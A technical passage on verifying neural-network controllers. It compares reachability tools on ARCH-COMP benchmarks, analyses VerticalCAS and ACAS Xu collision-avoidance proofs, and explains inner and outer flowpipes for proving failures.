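*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) replaces ReachNN with CROWN. CROWN's linear bounds depend on the network's weights through a known sequence of operations, so backpropagation can compute the gradients without shifting the parameters and recomputing the sets. In one test on an oscillator, training took 45 seconds, compared with 188 seconds for a method that used numerical gradients.

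At each training step, CROWN computes a chain of boxes from the initial set. The training objective rewards boxes whose centres are close to the goal and penalises overlap with obstacles. It also penalises the total volume of the boxes, which pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds.

The test closest to the navigation problem uses a discrete unicycle model that has to pass two obstacles. The initial position and heading are uncertain by 0.1 in each direction. With a linear controller, the simulated trajectories avoided the obstacles but the computed boxes overlapped one of them, so the result was inconclusive. With a network of three hidden layers, the boxes avoided both obstacles and reached the goal after 24 steps.

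Penalties during training guarantee nothing by themselves, because the optimiser may leave some overlap with an obstacle if that improves the score elsewhere. Chaudhury and colleagues note that the resulting system may violate its specification. The proof comes from checking the final controller's boxes against the obstacles and the goal. As with CLIPPER, it covers only the discrete steps, not the time between them.

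### Easier to verify is not the same as safer

Chaudhury and colleagues also trained two controllers for the same task, one with a weight of 4 on the volume term and the other with 0.05. The two systems behaved almost identically in simulation, and their true reachable sets were also nearly the same, as far as sampling could show. However, the boxes for the first controller were much smaller, so a fast verifier could prove more about it.

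A small change to any ReLU network shows how this is possible. We add two neurons that receive the same input, between −1 and 1, and give them output weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions always cancel, so the controller issues the same commands as before and is just as safe. But linear bound propagation bounds each neuron separately and can only place their joint contribution between −0.5 and 0.5, which makes the new controller harder to verify.

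A controller can also be easy to verify but useless. If the network always returned zero, the robot would stay where it started, and a tool could quickly prove that it avoids the obstacle and never reaches the goal. Training that rewards small computed sets therefore needs a separate reward for completing the task. Such training may also discourage reactions that the task requires. Wang and colleagues point out that their car has to brake hard and then accelerate, which needs a controller whose output changes steeply with its input, and ReachNN's errors become large for such controllers.

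In the navigation problem, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers meet the same specification from every point of the same initial set, so neither is safer by that requirement. The second controller may tolerate larger errors in the starting position, as the name "robust" suggests, but the competition didn't test this. A test would have to increase the error for each controller until it found a violation of the specification.

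## Pendulums: one problem, different verdicts

The double pendulum in ARCH-COMP also comes with two controllers, named "less robust" and "more robust". In 2026, two tools proved that the less robust controller meets its requirement. CORA analysed the same system but got an inconclusive result. Three tools showed that the more robust controller violates its own requirement.

The pendulum has two links, with the second attached to the end of the first. Each link has length 0.5 and a mass of 0.5 at its end. A torque acts on each link, and the controller should keep both upright. The four state variables are the links' angles from the vertical and their angular velocities. All four start between 1.0 and 1.3, so both links lean 57 to 74 degrees to one side and are falling outward.

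| | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Time between readings | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Duration | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Permitted range of all four variables | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| CORA | unknown, 5.6 s | falsified, 5.6 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 67 s (225 pieces) | falsified, 1.2 s |
| JuliaReach | verified, 825 s (72 pieces) | falsified, 0.4 s |

The names do not conflict with the verdicts, because the more robust controller has to meet a tighter requirement. Suppose a link starts with an angle and an angular velocity of 1.3, and the controller reduces its velocity at a constant rate. To keep the angle below 1.5 without driving the velocity below −1.5 within 0.4 seconds, this rate must be between 4.2 and 7.0. Any rate between 1.2 and 3.0 meets the other requirement. The more robust controller therefore has to brake the links much harder from the same starting state. The competition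 didn't test either controller against the other's requirement, so the results don't show which tolerates more error.

### Why one tool returned "unknown"

For the less robust controller, CORA found no violation in random simulations but could not prove that none existed. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach did prove this, so CORA's computed sets were evidently too large for a proof.

Other settings might have led to a different verdict. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's developers tuned its parameters to balance precision against computing time. The developers accepted a run of 412 seconds for the standard navigation controller, but their double-pendulum run ended after 5.6 seconds.

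Both successful tools split the initial set, but differently. CROWN-Reach divided each angle into five parts and each velocity into three. JuliaReach divided each angle into two parts, the first link's velocity into three and the second link's into six. JuliaReach used fewer pieces but took more than ten times as long. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records that it had needed 2,399 seconds for the same proof a year earlier. NNV, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, could not reach a verdict on either controller.

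These results also depend on the developers' knowledge of the problems. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that participants usually know all the specifications in advance and can tune their tools to them, whereas outside users usually run the default settings. Someone who applies one of these tools to a new pendulum may therefore get "unknown" where an expert would have found a proof.

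### Falsification and validated simulation

Tools usually look for a violating trajectory by simulating runs from random or hand-picked starting states. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both falsified the more robust controller from the corner of the initial set where all four variables equal 1.3. Both links lean furthest and fall fastest there, so it is a natural place to look, although the worst starting state need not be a corner. In JuliaReach's run, the violation occurs within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds.

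This search takes much less computation than a proof for the whole box. JuliaReach's *Inverted Two-Link Pendulum* explains that starting from one point and computing a shorter time span is enough. The computation can also be coarser. For the double pendulum, JuliaReach's developers set an error tolerance of 10⁻² for the falsification and 10⁻⁹ for the proof.

However, an ordinary simulation does not prove a violation, because the solver's error has no guaranteed bound. Even good solvers only estimate the error, and shorten the time step when the estimate is large.

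A one-variable loop shows how this can lead to a wrong verdict. Let the plant be x′ = u, with a controller that continuously applies u = −x, and start at x = 1.66. The exact state after half a second is 1.66e^(−0.5), or about 1.007. The Euler formula with steps of 0.05 seconds multiplies the state by 0.95 ten times, which gives about 0.994. If x is required to stay at or above 1 for this half second, the simulation shows a violation that does not exist. If x must be at most 1 at the end, the simulation misses a real violation.

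A validated simulation computes an interval that is certain to contain the state. In this example, it can use the series

e^(−0.5) = 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.0208 + …,

whose partial sums lie alternately below and above the true value. The sums of the first two and the first three terms place the final state between 0.83 and 1.04. This interval contains 1, so it leaves the second requirement open. With one more term, the interval runs from 1.003 to 1.038. All of it lies above 1, which proves the violation.

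For a plant with a neural network, a flowpipe from the suspicious starting state replaces this interval. Only computation error widens its sets, not the spread of the initial box, so they usually stay thin. One set entirely inside the forbidden region is enough to prove a violation, so the tool does not need to under-approximate the reachable set of the whole box.

The tools differ in whether they take this second step:

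| Tool | Search for a violation | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | random simulations | reachability analysis of the violating run |
| JuliaReach | a starting point chosen in advance | flowpipe from that point |
| CROWN-Reach | simulations from sampled points | none described |
| immrax | for the single pendulum, a simulation from a corner | none described |
| NNV (2025) | for the airplane, a smaller initial region | the computed sets themselves |

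For the double pendulum, the missing confirmation in CROWN-Reach matters little, because CORA and JuliaReach both prove that the controller violates the requirement.

### The airplane

The airplane problem shows why falsification can succeed on a system that would be very hard to verify. Six of the plant's 12 state variables, three velocities and three orientation angles, start at uncertain values between 0 and 1. These ranges are far wider than in most other problems in the competition. The sideways position and the three angles must all stay between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds.

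A single trajectory is enough to settle the question, whereas splitting each uncertain variable into ten parts would produce a million pieces. JuliaReach's developers started from the corner with the highest value of every variable, and the sideways position left its permitted range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. The plant's equations give an initial sideways speed of 1.27 at that corner. At a constant 1.27, the airplane would need 0.79 seconds to cover the permitted distance of 1, so its sideways speed must rise before it crosses the limit.

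JuliaReach falsified the requirement in 1.9 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 6.1 and CORA in 6.8. In 2025, NNV had taken 36 seconds. As with the double pendulum, JuliaReach's *Airplane* run uses one initial point and a shorter time span.

The controller could still succeed from some starting states, since smaller velocities and angles might give it enough time to correct the sideways motion. The competition includes proofs for a reduced box for the quadrotor and the cart-pole but not for this controller, so the published results don't show how much error it tolerates.

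### The single pendulum and the moment of control

Three tools verified the single pendulum in 2026. A fourth, immrax, falsified it but analysed a different closed loop, so the verdicts don't necessarily conflict. CORA's "unknown" for the double pendulum is inconclusive and so doesn't contradict any other verdict.

The pendulum is a single link with the same length and mass as before. With the competition's constants, its equation is

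θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8T,

where θ is the angle from upright and T the torque. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175, and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.2. From 0.5 to 1 second, the angle must stay between 0 and 1. The pendulum may therefore begin outside the permitted range, still moving away from it, and has half a second to get inside. The controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds, so it issues ten commands before the requirement begins to apply.

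CROWN-Reach verified this system in 0.6 seconds, and CORA and JuliaReach took 4.1 seconds each. NNV had also verified it in 2025, after dividing the initial set into 1,400 pieces. JuliaReach needed only 12 because its developers made them different sizes. The piece at the upper corner, where the pendulum leans furthest and moves outward fastest, measures 0.015 by 0.02, while the one at the opposite corner measures 0.1 by 0.09.

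The controller meets this requirement only narrowly. *Inverted Pendulum*, a page of JuliaReach's documentation, also tests an initial set with angles up to 1.2 radians. In the flowpipe computed from the upper corner of that set, the set covering 0.5 to 0.509 seconds lies entirely above 1. With the velocity range fixed, the largest permissible starting angle is therefore between 1.175 and 1.2 radians, a range of less than 1.5 degrees.

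The program on this page also distinguishes a failed test from proof of the opposite verdict. It prints that the property "may be violated" if it cannot verify the requirement, and "may be satisfied" if it cannot falsify the requirement.

immrax cannot model sample-and-hold, so the torque in its version of the loop changes continuously with the state. When immrax's developers simulated this version from the upper corner of the competition's initial set, the pendulum was still outside the permitted range after 0.5 seconds.

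The controller that reacts without delay also performs worse in the one-variable loop. If the controller reads x every 0.05 seconds and holds u = −x in between, each period multiplies the state by exactly 0.95. After half a second, x is 0.994, which was a numerical error for the continuous loop but is exact for the sampled one. If x must be at most 1 at that time, the sampled controller meets the requirement, while the continuous one fails because it ends at 1.007. While x is falling, the held command pushes harder than the continuous command would because it is based on an earlier, larger value of x.

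A similar effect may help the pendulum's controller. As the link swings back towards the upright position, a held torque is still based on an earlier moment, when the link was further away or moving back more slowly. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the network need not behave like this simple formula. However, the margin is so small that a slight change in the motion could reverse the verdict.

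Shortening the control period can therefore invalidate a proof. If the controller in the one-variable example reads the state every 0.025 seconds instead of every 0.05, the final value rises from 0.994 to 1.0005 and breaks the requirement. If immrax's simulation is correct, the pendulum would also break its requirement at a short enough period, because shorter periods bring the sampled loop closer to the continuous one. An engineer who changes the control period has to repeat the verification, even if the plant and the network stay the same.

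The evidence is stronger for the sampled loop's verdict, since three tools independently prove the requirement. For the continuous loop, immrax's developers show one simulation and a computed reachable set but do not describe a validated simulation of the violating run. The other tools' proofs concern the sampled loop, so they can neither confirm nor refute this result.

### Attitude control: an unresolved contradiction

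The competition's organisers also attribute a disagreement on the attitude-control problem to continuous feedback. Here, though, it is unclear what immrax found.

The plant is a rotating rigid body with six state variables, three for its angular velocity and three for its orientation. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets three torques every 0.1 seconds. Each variable starts within a range only 0.01 wide. The unsafe set is defined by a range for each variable, and for 3 seconds the six variables must never all be in their unsafe ranges at once.

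CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove in 3 to 7 seconds that the body avoids this set. Yet the problem description ends by stating that the aim is to show that the specification "does not hold". The immrax results table lists the problem as falsified, but the accompanying text says that its developers verified it.

The 2025 report contains the same contradiction between table and text. Its discussion section supports the table. There, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues write that immrax finds counterexamples for the single pendulum and attitude control, while the other tools that solve these problems verify both. The 2026 discussion still presents these two problems as the clearest cases in which continuous feedback changes the outcome.

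This makes "falsified" the more likely reading but doesn't settle it. For the single pendulum, immrax's developers identify the starting state of a violating run. For attitude control, they show only a computed reachable set, plotted for two of the six variables. Such a plot can't prove a violation, because the body may be inside the unsafe ranges for those two variables and outside those for the other four. The verdicts in the discussion sections may also come from the tables. Holzinger and Ladner say each tool should write its results to a standard file for reuse in the report, so a wrong label in that file could end up in both the tables and the discussion. They deemed all four tools repeatable, but rerunning a tool would reproduce any wrong label.

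The problem's wording suggests another explanation. If "the specification" means reaching the unsafe set, then disproving it means proving that the body stays safe. That would agree with the other three tools' proofs and with immrax's text, and the "falsified" in immrax's table could refer to the same result. This reading would not explain the counterexamples mentioned in 2025.

In the discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, immrax proved that the body avoids the unsafe set, but that comparison used a third version of the system. The requirement is verified for the sample-and-hold loop but remains open in the published reports for the continuous one. A validated simulation that enters all six unsafe ranges at the same moment would prove a violation, and a flowpipe that stays clear of the unsafe set would rule one out.

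## Aircraft collision avoidance: proofs that cover only some behaviours

VerticalCAS is a simplified collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. Its neural networks choose among nine fixed advisories, and the pilot may respond to most of them in several ways. The ARCH-COMP requirement covers every permitted response, but in 2026 the tools checked only one or two fixed ways of responding. Some of their proofs therefore do not settle whether the system meets the full requirement.

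Julian and Kochenderfer based VerticalCAS loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019). VerticalCAS entered the competition a year later.

### The loop

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft, which flies level. The state consists of the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship (h), the ownship's climb rate (v), the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally (τ), and the previous advisory. Each possible previous advisory has its own network. Every second, the matching network uses h, v and τ to compute a score for each of the nine advisories, and the pilot receives the one with the highest score.

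| Advisory | Accelerations the pilot may choose |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | g/3 |

Here g is 32.2 ft/s². If a climb or descent advisory is repeated and the aircraft already complies with it, the acceleration is zero. (The competition reports give the advised rates in feet per second, but 1,500 ft/s would be faster than sound. Julian and Kochenderfer give them per minute.) With an acceleration a, the state one second later is

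h − v − a/2, v + a, τ − 1.

At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, τ is 25 seconds, and the previous advisory is "clear of conflict". The ownship is descending towards the intruder, with a climb rate of −19.5, −22.5, −25.5 or −28.5 ft/s.

In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The competition's requirement concerns only the vertical distance, which must exceed 100 feet after each of the first ten seconds. During that time τ falls from 25 to 15, so the aircraft are still far apart horizontally, and a violation is not yet a near collision. Proving that the requirement holds also does not rule out a near collision 15 seconds later.

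### Controllers with discrete outputs

The earlier controllers produced a continuous command, which a tool could enclose in an interval or a polynomial. That works badly here because, if one part of the current set leads to "climb" and another to "descend", an interval containing both responses also contains flying straight on, which neither advisory permits before the pilot has complied.

A tool can instead bound the nine scores over the current set and keep every advisory that could score highest. Suppose three of the scores lie in [2, 5], [4, 6] and [0, 3], and the other six are always negative. The third advisory cannot score highest, because it scores at most 3 and the second scores at least 4. Either of the first two could, so the tool continues with each in a separate branch, and each branch uses a different network at the next reading. The tool proves the requirement only if every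 branch meets it.

A tool that compares only the ranges of the scores may keep advisories that never have the highest score. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1 and two advisories have scores 2x + 1 and 2x, the ranges are [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], which overlap even though the first score is always higher by 1. A tool that bounds the difference between the scores can discard the second advisory and avoid a needless branch.

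Missing a possible advisory invalidates the proof because the analysis then leaves out real trajectories, whereas keeping an impossible one only makes the computed set larger. Julian and Kochenderfer show that sampling can cause this mistake. They divided the states of a simpler test problem, a car that has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, into 341,523 cells. In each cell they looked for every action that the network could choose. Testing 100 random points per cell missed one action in one cell. ReluVal, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds, found all 344,127 combinations of cell and action in 73 seconds. Fewer than 1 per cent of the cells therefore allowed more than one action, which suggests that branching is rare when the cells are small.

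The pilot's choice of acceleration also adds branches. Even if only one advisory is possible each second, a choice of three accelerations each second gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences over the ten seconds.

### Fixing the pilot's choice

Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, allowed tools that could not handle all these choices efficiently to assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the worst one. The worst acceleration is the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder or takes it less far away.

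All the 2026 results use this simplification. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked both strategies and gave the same verdicts throughout. JuliaReach checked only "middle" and gave the same verdicts for it, and immrax has no result for this problem. No run took more than 0.4 seconds. The last column of the table shows what the verdicts imply for the original requirement, which allows any permitted acceleration.

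| Initial climb rate | Always middle | Always worst | Any permitted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified | inconclusive |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified | falsified |
| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified | falsified |

Fixing the pilot's choice removes trajectories and adds none, so the restricted loop's reachable set under-approximates that of the full loop. It can therefore disprove the full requirement but not prove it.

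The tools may still over-approximate the restricted loop, as CROWN-Reach does when it bounds the network's scores. This makes the proof sound for the assumed pilot, but the computed set may not cover the behaviour of other pilots.

The model allows a pilot to always pick the worst acceleration, so the full requirement fails at a starting climb rate of −22.5. The proof for the middle strategy is correct, but it is not enough to settle the full requirement. The competition's specification lists all four climb rates as possible starting values, so the specification as a whole is false. Only the case of −19.5 remains undecided.

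### Why the verdict changes at −22.5

The verdicts at −22.5 can be checked by hand for the most difficult starting point, 129 feet above the intruder. The proofs for the middle strategy imply that the networks advise the pilot to climb or not to descend in the first second. If they gave "clear of conflict" instead, the middle pilot would not accelerate, and even the strongest braking in the next second would leave only 89 feet of separation, which would contradict the proofs.

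If the advisory is "do not descend" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" for the first three seconds, the vertical separation is as follows.

| Pilot's acceleration | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, 7g/24 | 111.2 ft | 102.8 ft | 103.8 ft |
| Worst, g/4 | 110.5 ft | 100.1 ft | 97.7 ft |

The middle pilot keeps a margin of almost 3 feet. The worst pilot brakes only slightly less but is inside the forbidden range after three seconds. The plant is a set of difference equations, so simulating such a run adds no error from solving a differential equation, and rounding error is tiny compared with the 2.3 feet by which the run misses the requirement.

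At −25.5, the separation from the same starting point is only 99.5 feet after two seconds, even if the pilot accelerates upwards at g/3, the maximum in the model. At −28.5 it is 93.5 feet. No choice of advisories could meet the requirement in either case, so these two "falsified" verdicts are not evidence of a fault in the networks.

### Can the worst pilot stand for all pilots?

At −19.5, the proof for the worst strategy would settle the full question if every other permitted response kept the aircraft at least as far apart. This may not hold, because the pilot in that strategy always picks the acceleration that is least helpful over the next second, and a choice that helps now can make the situation worse later.

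One reason is that pilots stop accelerating once they comply. Suppose the advisory is always "do not descend" and the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder. A pilot who brakes at g/3 stops descending within two seconds and then climbs at 2.0 ft/s. A pilot who brakes at g/4, supposedly the worst case, needs a third second but then climbs at 4.7 ft/s. After ten seconds, the separation is 127 feet with the harder braking and 139 feet with the gentler braking.

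The advisories can also differ. After harder braking, the ownship is higher and descending more slowly, so a network might return to "clear of conflict" earlier. The pilot may then accelerate downwards at g/8, which "do not descend" would have prohibited.

A proof could avoid comparing pilots altogether. A pilot who brakes at g/4 or more from a descent of 19.5 ft/s loses at most

19.5² / (2 × 8.05) = 23.6 feet

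before levelling off. From 129 feet, that leaves a separation of at least 105.4 feet. The requirement would therefore hold for every permitted choice if two facts about the networks were established: that they demand upward acceleration until the ownship has levelled off, and that no later advisory lets it come back within 100 feet before the ten seconds are over.

Sasaki and colleagues give neither this argument nor any other for treating the worst strategy as representative. CROWN-Reach checks that a single advisory is possible at each step, but only for the states that its fixed pilot can reach. The check would also have to cover the states reached through every other sequence of choices.

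Checking every sequence of choices may not need much computing. If only one advisory is possible at each step, the tree of all choices contains 88,572 steps. CORA took 0.12 seconds to run ten steps of the worst strategy at −19.5. At that speed, the whole tree would take about 17 minutes, plus the time for any extra branches from uncertain advisories. The result would still cover only the three listed accelerations, whereas Julian and Kochenderfer allow any value between g/4 and g/3.

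### The original proof and pilot delay

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer analysed VerticalCAS without fixing the pilot's choice. They divided the state space into small rectangles, covering altitudes up to 3,000 feet above or below the ownship and climb or descent rates up to 2,500 ft/min. Combining these rectangles with the 41 values of τ from 0 to 40 and the nine previous advisories gave 3.65 million cells.

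For each cell and each of the nine advisories, they used a network verifier called Reluplex to check whether any state in the cell could produce that advisory. The 32.8 million queries took 175 hours of processor time. The results formed a list of possible advisories for each cell, so the rest of the computation did not need the networks.

The analysis starts 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. It treats every altitude and climb rate in the grid as possible and assumes that the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". For each reachable cell and each advisory on its list, the method computes the ranges of altitude and climb rate that the permitted accelerations can produce. It then marks every cell that overlaps these ranges as reachable one second later, which over-approximates the set of reachable states.

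When τ reached zero, no marked cell overlapped the range within 100 feet of the intruder. This proves that the system prevents a near collision at that moment whenever the intruder flies level and the pilot stays within the acceleration limits. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot accelerate at up to g/2, the computed set overlapped the collision zone, so the result was inconclusive.

Their proof is consistent with the competition's "falsified" verdicts, because the proof concerns the moment when τ is zero and the competition's violations occur more than 20 seconds earlier. The competition also starts with the ownship already close above the intruder and descending, without any earlier alert. If VerticalCAS has been running since τ = 40, that situation may never arise.

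The proof assumes that the pilot reacts at once. To model a delay of up to three seconds, Julian and Kochenderfer recorded the recent advisories that could have led to each cell and let the pilot follow any of them. The computed set then overlapped the collision zone. They describe how a real near collision could happen. The system tells an ownship slightly below the intruder to descend, but the pilot is still climbing and passes above the intruder. The system then switches its advice to "climb", just as the pilot begins to follow the earlier instruction to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet.

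They then added a rule outside the networks that prevents the system from reversing direction more than once. With this rule and no changes to the networks, the computed set avoided the collision zone despite the three-second delay.

### Turn advisories and the undecided tenth

In 2020, Clavière and colleagues studied ACAS Xu, a related system for unmanned aircraft that advises turns instead of climbs. Five networks, again one for each previous advisory, score the options of flying straight and turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. This system selects the option with the lowest score.

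Their method represents the reachable states as boxes, each paired with one command. For each one-second period, it uses validated simulation to enclose the aircraft's motion, including between readings, and ReluVal to bound the five scores. It then creates a new box-command pair for every command that could have the lowest score. In the worst case, five commands over 20 seconds would produce 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion.

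To prevent this, the method limits the number of boxes at each reading to five. When there are more, it repeatedly encloses the two closest boxes with the same command in one larger box. This keeps the analysis sound but adds states that no trajectory reaches. The method never joins boxes with different commands, because the command determines which network runs next.

The initial set contains every position and heading at which an intruder can enter the sensors' 8,000-foot range. Clavière and colleagues divided the circle at that range into 629 arcs and the possible headings for each arc into 316 slices, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. If the analysis of a box failed, they cut it into eight smaller ones, and if necessary cut those into eight again.

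After about 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the initial set. The remaining 9.7 per cent is undecided. They did not search it for violating trajectories, so it may contain real collisions or none. The percentage measures a share of the starting boxes and is not a probability of safety, since some encounters may be much more common than others.

Undecided cases were more common when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. The method proved safety for about 75 per cent of those starting states, compared with 85 to 100 per cent elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest using these results in flight, so that the aircraft could switch to a more robust controller if an encounter begins in an undecided region.

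This analysis also restricts the aircraft's behaviour by assuming that the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate, both aircraft keep constant speeds, and the intruder flies straight at the same altitude. The proof would not apply if the intruder turned, even for an encounter that began in the region proved safe.

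## Inner and outer flowpipes: proving that a controller fails

The undecided tenth of the ACAS Xu encounters may contain collisions. An inner flowpipe, which under-approximates the reachable states, would prove that some of them do if it touched the collision zone. RINO, Goubault and Putot's tool, computes both inner and outer flowpipes.

### The one-dimensional rule

Take a function f on an interval with centre c and radius r, and suppose that its slope there always lies between a and b, both positive. By the mean value theorem, the rise from f(c) to f(c + r) equals r times the slope at some point in between, so it is at least ar and at most br. The same limits apply to the drop from f(c) to f(c − r). Since f is continuous, it also takes every value between its two end values. Therefore

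[f(c) − ar, f(c) + ar] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [f(c) − br, f(c) + br].

For a decreasing function, the rule uses the absolute values of the slopes. If the slope might be zero or change sign somewhere in the interval, a is 0 and the inner interval shrinks to the single value f(c).

This rule gives the two intervals in the earlier squaring example. On [2, 3], f(c) is 6.25 and the slope 2x lies between 4 and 6, so the inner interval is 6.25 ± 2, or [4.25, 8.25], and the outer one is 6.25 ± 3, or [3.25, 9.25].

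### The gap in a robustness test

With the centre fixed at 2.5 and the radius left open, the slope lies between 5 − 2r and 5 + 2r. The upper ends of the three intervals are then

outer: 6.25 + 5r + 2r²
true: 6.25 + 5r + r²
inner: 6.25 + 5r − 2r².

Setting each expression equal to 8.5, where the unsafe values begin, gives the limits of the earlier robustness test: about 0.389 for the outer bound, 0.415 for the true range and 0.589 for the inner bound.

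Most of the radii that the two bounds leave inconclusive are above the true limit, where the system is unsafe. A single run from the upper corner, 2.5 + r, would show the failure at any radius above 0.415. At 0.42, the run ends at 2.92² = 8.526. If this run replaced the inner bound, only radii from 0.389 to 0.415 would remain inconclusive.

The inner bound is less accurate here because its upper end falls short of the true one by 3r², while the outer bound overshoots by only r². The two errors are swapped at the lower end, so the inner bound would be more accurate if low values were unsafe.

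Goubault and Putot describe a refinement that divides the input interval into a core and one or more surrounding rings, each with its own slope bounds. On [2, 3] with one ring, the slope lies between 4.5 and 5.5 in the core, from 2.25 to 2.75, and between 4 and 6 in the ring. This raises the upper end of the inner interval from 8.25 to 6.25 + 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.375. In the robustness test, the refinement certifies radii up to 0.402 and proves failure for radii from 0.536 upward. As the rings get thinner, these two limits approach 0.415 and 0.5. The failure limit stays above the true limit because the inner interval has to be symmetric about f(c).

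Splitting the initial set is another option. The upper half of [2, 3] has the inner interval [6.31, 8.81], which proves failure at a radius of 0.5. The lower half has the inner interval [4.06, 6.06], which leaves a gap between 6.06 and 6.31. With one variable, the values in the gap are also reachable, by continuity. In several dimensions, the reachable set can be curved, so a shape that covers two inner boxes may include states that no trajectory reaches.

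### From a function to a closed loop

In a closed loop, f maps the initial state to the state at time t. It has no formula, but the rule needs only an enclosure of the trajectory from the centre of the initial set and bounds on the sensitivities. These are the derivatives of the state variables at time t with respect to the initial values.

The sensitivities follow a differential equation of their own. For a plant x′ = F(x, u) whose network N last read the state at time kh, the matrix S of sensitivities obeys

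S′(t) = (∂F/∂x) S(t) + (∂F/∂u) N′(x(kh)) S(kh).

The second term accounts for the held command, which depends on the initial state through the last reading. RINO encloses the solutions with Taylor expansions in time and zonotopes in the state space. It needs the network's derivative N′, so it accepts sigmoid and tanh activations but not ReLU.

With several initial variables, the sum a₁r₁ + … + aₙrₙ replaces ar, where aᵢ is the smallest absolute sensitivity to variable i. The value f(c) also becomes an interval [m₁, m₂], because even the trajectory from the centre carries computation error. To stay on the safe side, the inner range has to start from the less favourable end each time:

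[m₂ − ar, m₁ + ar].

Wider enclosures thus give larger outer sets and smaller inner ones. If m₂ − m₁ exceeds 2ar, the inner set's lower end lies above its upper end, so the set is empty.

Computing the sensitivities can multiply the running time. In *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, Goubault and Putot analyse a quadrotor with a conventional controller and 14 state variables over a time horizon of 5 seconds. The outer flowpipe alone took 6.3 seconds to compute, and both flowpipes together took 996 seconds.

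RINO has two methods for discrete-time systems. The faster one computes each inner set from the previous one, so once an inner set is empty, all later ones are empty too. The slower one avoids this by going back to the initial set for every step. Goubault and Putot compared the two on a five-variable model, with no network, of how honeybees choose a nest site. The faster method took 1.7 seconds, but its sets were imprecise after 800 steps and later diverged. The slower method took 57 seconds and covered 1,500 steps.

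### Why a good controller makes inner sets vanish

A controller that works well brings trajectories together, and this can empty the inner set. Suppose a loop shrinks every deviation by 10 per cent per cycle, the initial radius is 0.1, and the tool adds an error of 0.001 to the central trajectory in each cycle. After 23 cycles, the true states spread over ±0.0089, but the error in the centre has grown to ±0.0091, so the inner set is empty. The outer set is ±0.018, about twice as wide as the true one, so it may still be tight enough for a safety proof.

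Inner sets can also vanish when the bounds on the sensitivities become too wide. If the bounds allow the sensitivity to an initial variable to be either positive or negative, that variable contributes nothing to the inner range, however strong its real effect. These bounds tend to widen over a long run, so failure is easiest to prove early on.

### Several variables at once

The rule gives a range for each state variable separately, which is enough for a requirement such as "x₁ never exceeds 1" but not for one such as avoiding an obstacle. If one trajectory is at (1.5, 2.5) and another is at (2.5, 1.5) at the same moment, each coordinate is between 1 and 2 in one of them, but neither trajectory is inside the square obstacle of the navigation problem. For over-approximations, the box formed by the separate ranges is always valid, but for under-approximations it usually includes unreachable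 states.

To prove that a whole box of combinations is reachable, RINO uses a stricter test, which Goubault and Putot derive in *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances*. The test assigns each initial variable to one output. It accepts a range for an output only if the variables assigned to that output can produce every value in the range, whatever values the other variables take.

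With two variables, suppose we want to reach the outputs (z₁, z₂). For every x₂ there is some x₁ that gives z₁, and for every x₁ there is some x₂ that gives z₂. Replacing x₁ and x₂ with these values maps the initial box continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some pair (x₁, x₂) unchanged, and that pair gives both outputs.

In the formula, the assigned variables widen the range by their smallest sensitivities, and all the others narrow it by their largest. One of Goubault and Putot's examples has two outputs and initial values between 0.9 and 1.1. Each output changes with its own variable at a slope between 6.8 and 9.2, and with the other at a slope between −0.4 and 0.4. The separate inner ranges are ±0.68. The joint inner box is narrower by 0.4 × 0.1 on each side, which makes it ±0.64, and the outer box is ±0.96. Swapping the variable assignments would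 make the inner box empty.

The test fails when an output depends about equally on several variables. When the oscillating cart's spring has turned a square of positions and velocities by 45 degrees, each output has a slope of about 0.71 in size for each variable. The gain and the loss cancel, leaving a single point, although an upright box with sides 0.71 times as long as the original square's would fit inside the turned square. Using a skewed box, a parallelogram that follows the main directions of the map, fixes this. For a pure rotation, it recovers the whole square.

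A skewed box doesn't help if the reachable set is flat. Only six of the 12 state variables in the competition's quadrotor are initially uncertain, so without disturbances its reachable set at any one time cannot contain a 12-dimensional box. A set can also become almost flat during the run if the controller drives all trajectories towards the same curve.

### "For all disturbances there exists"

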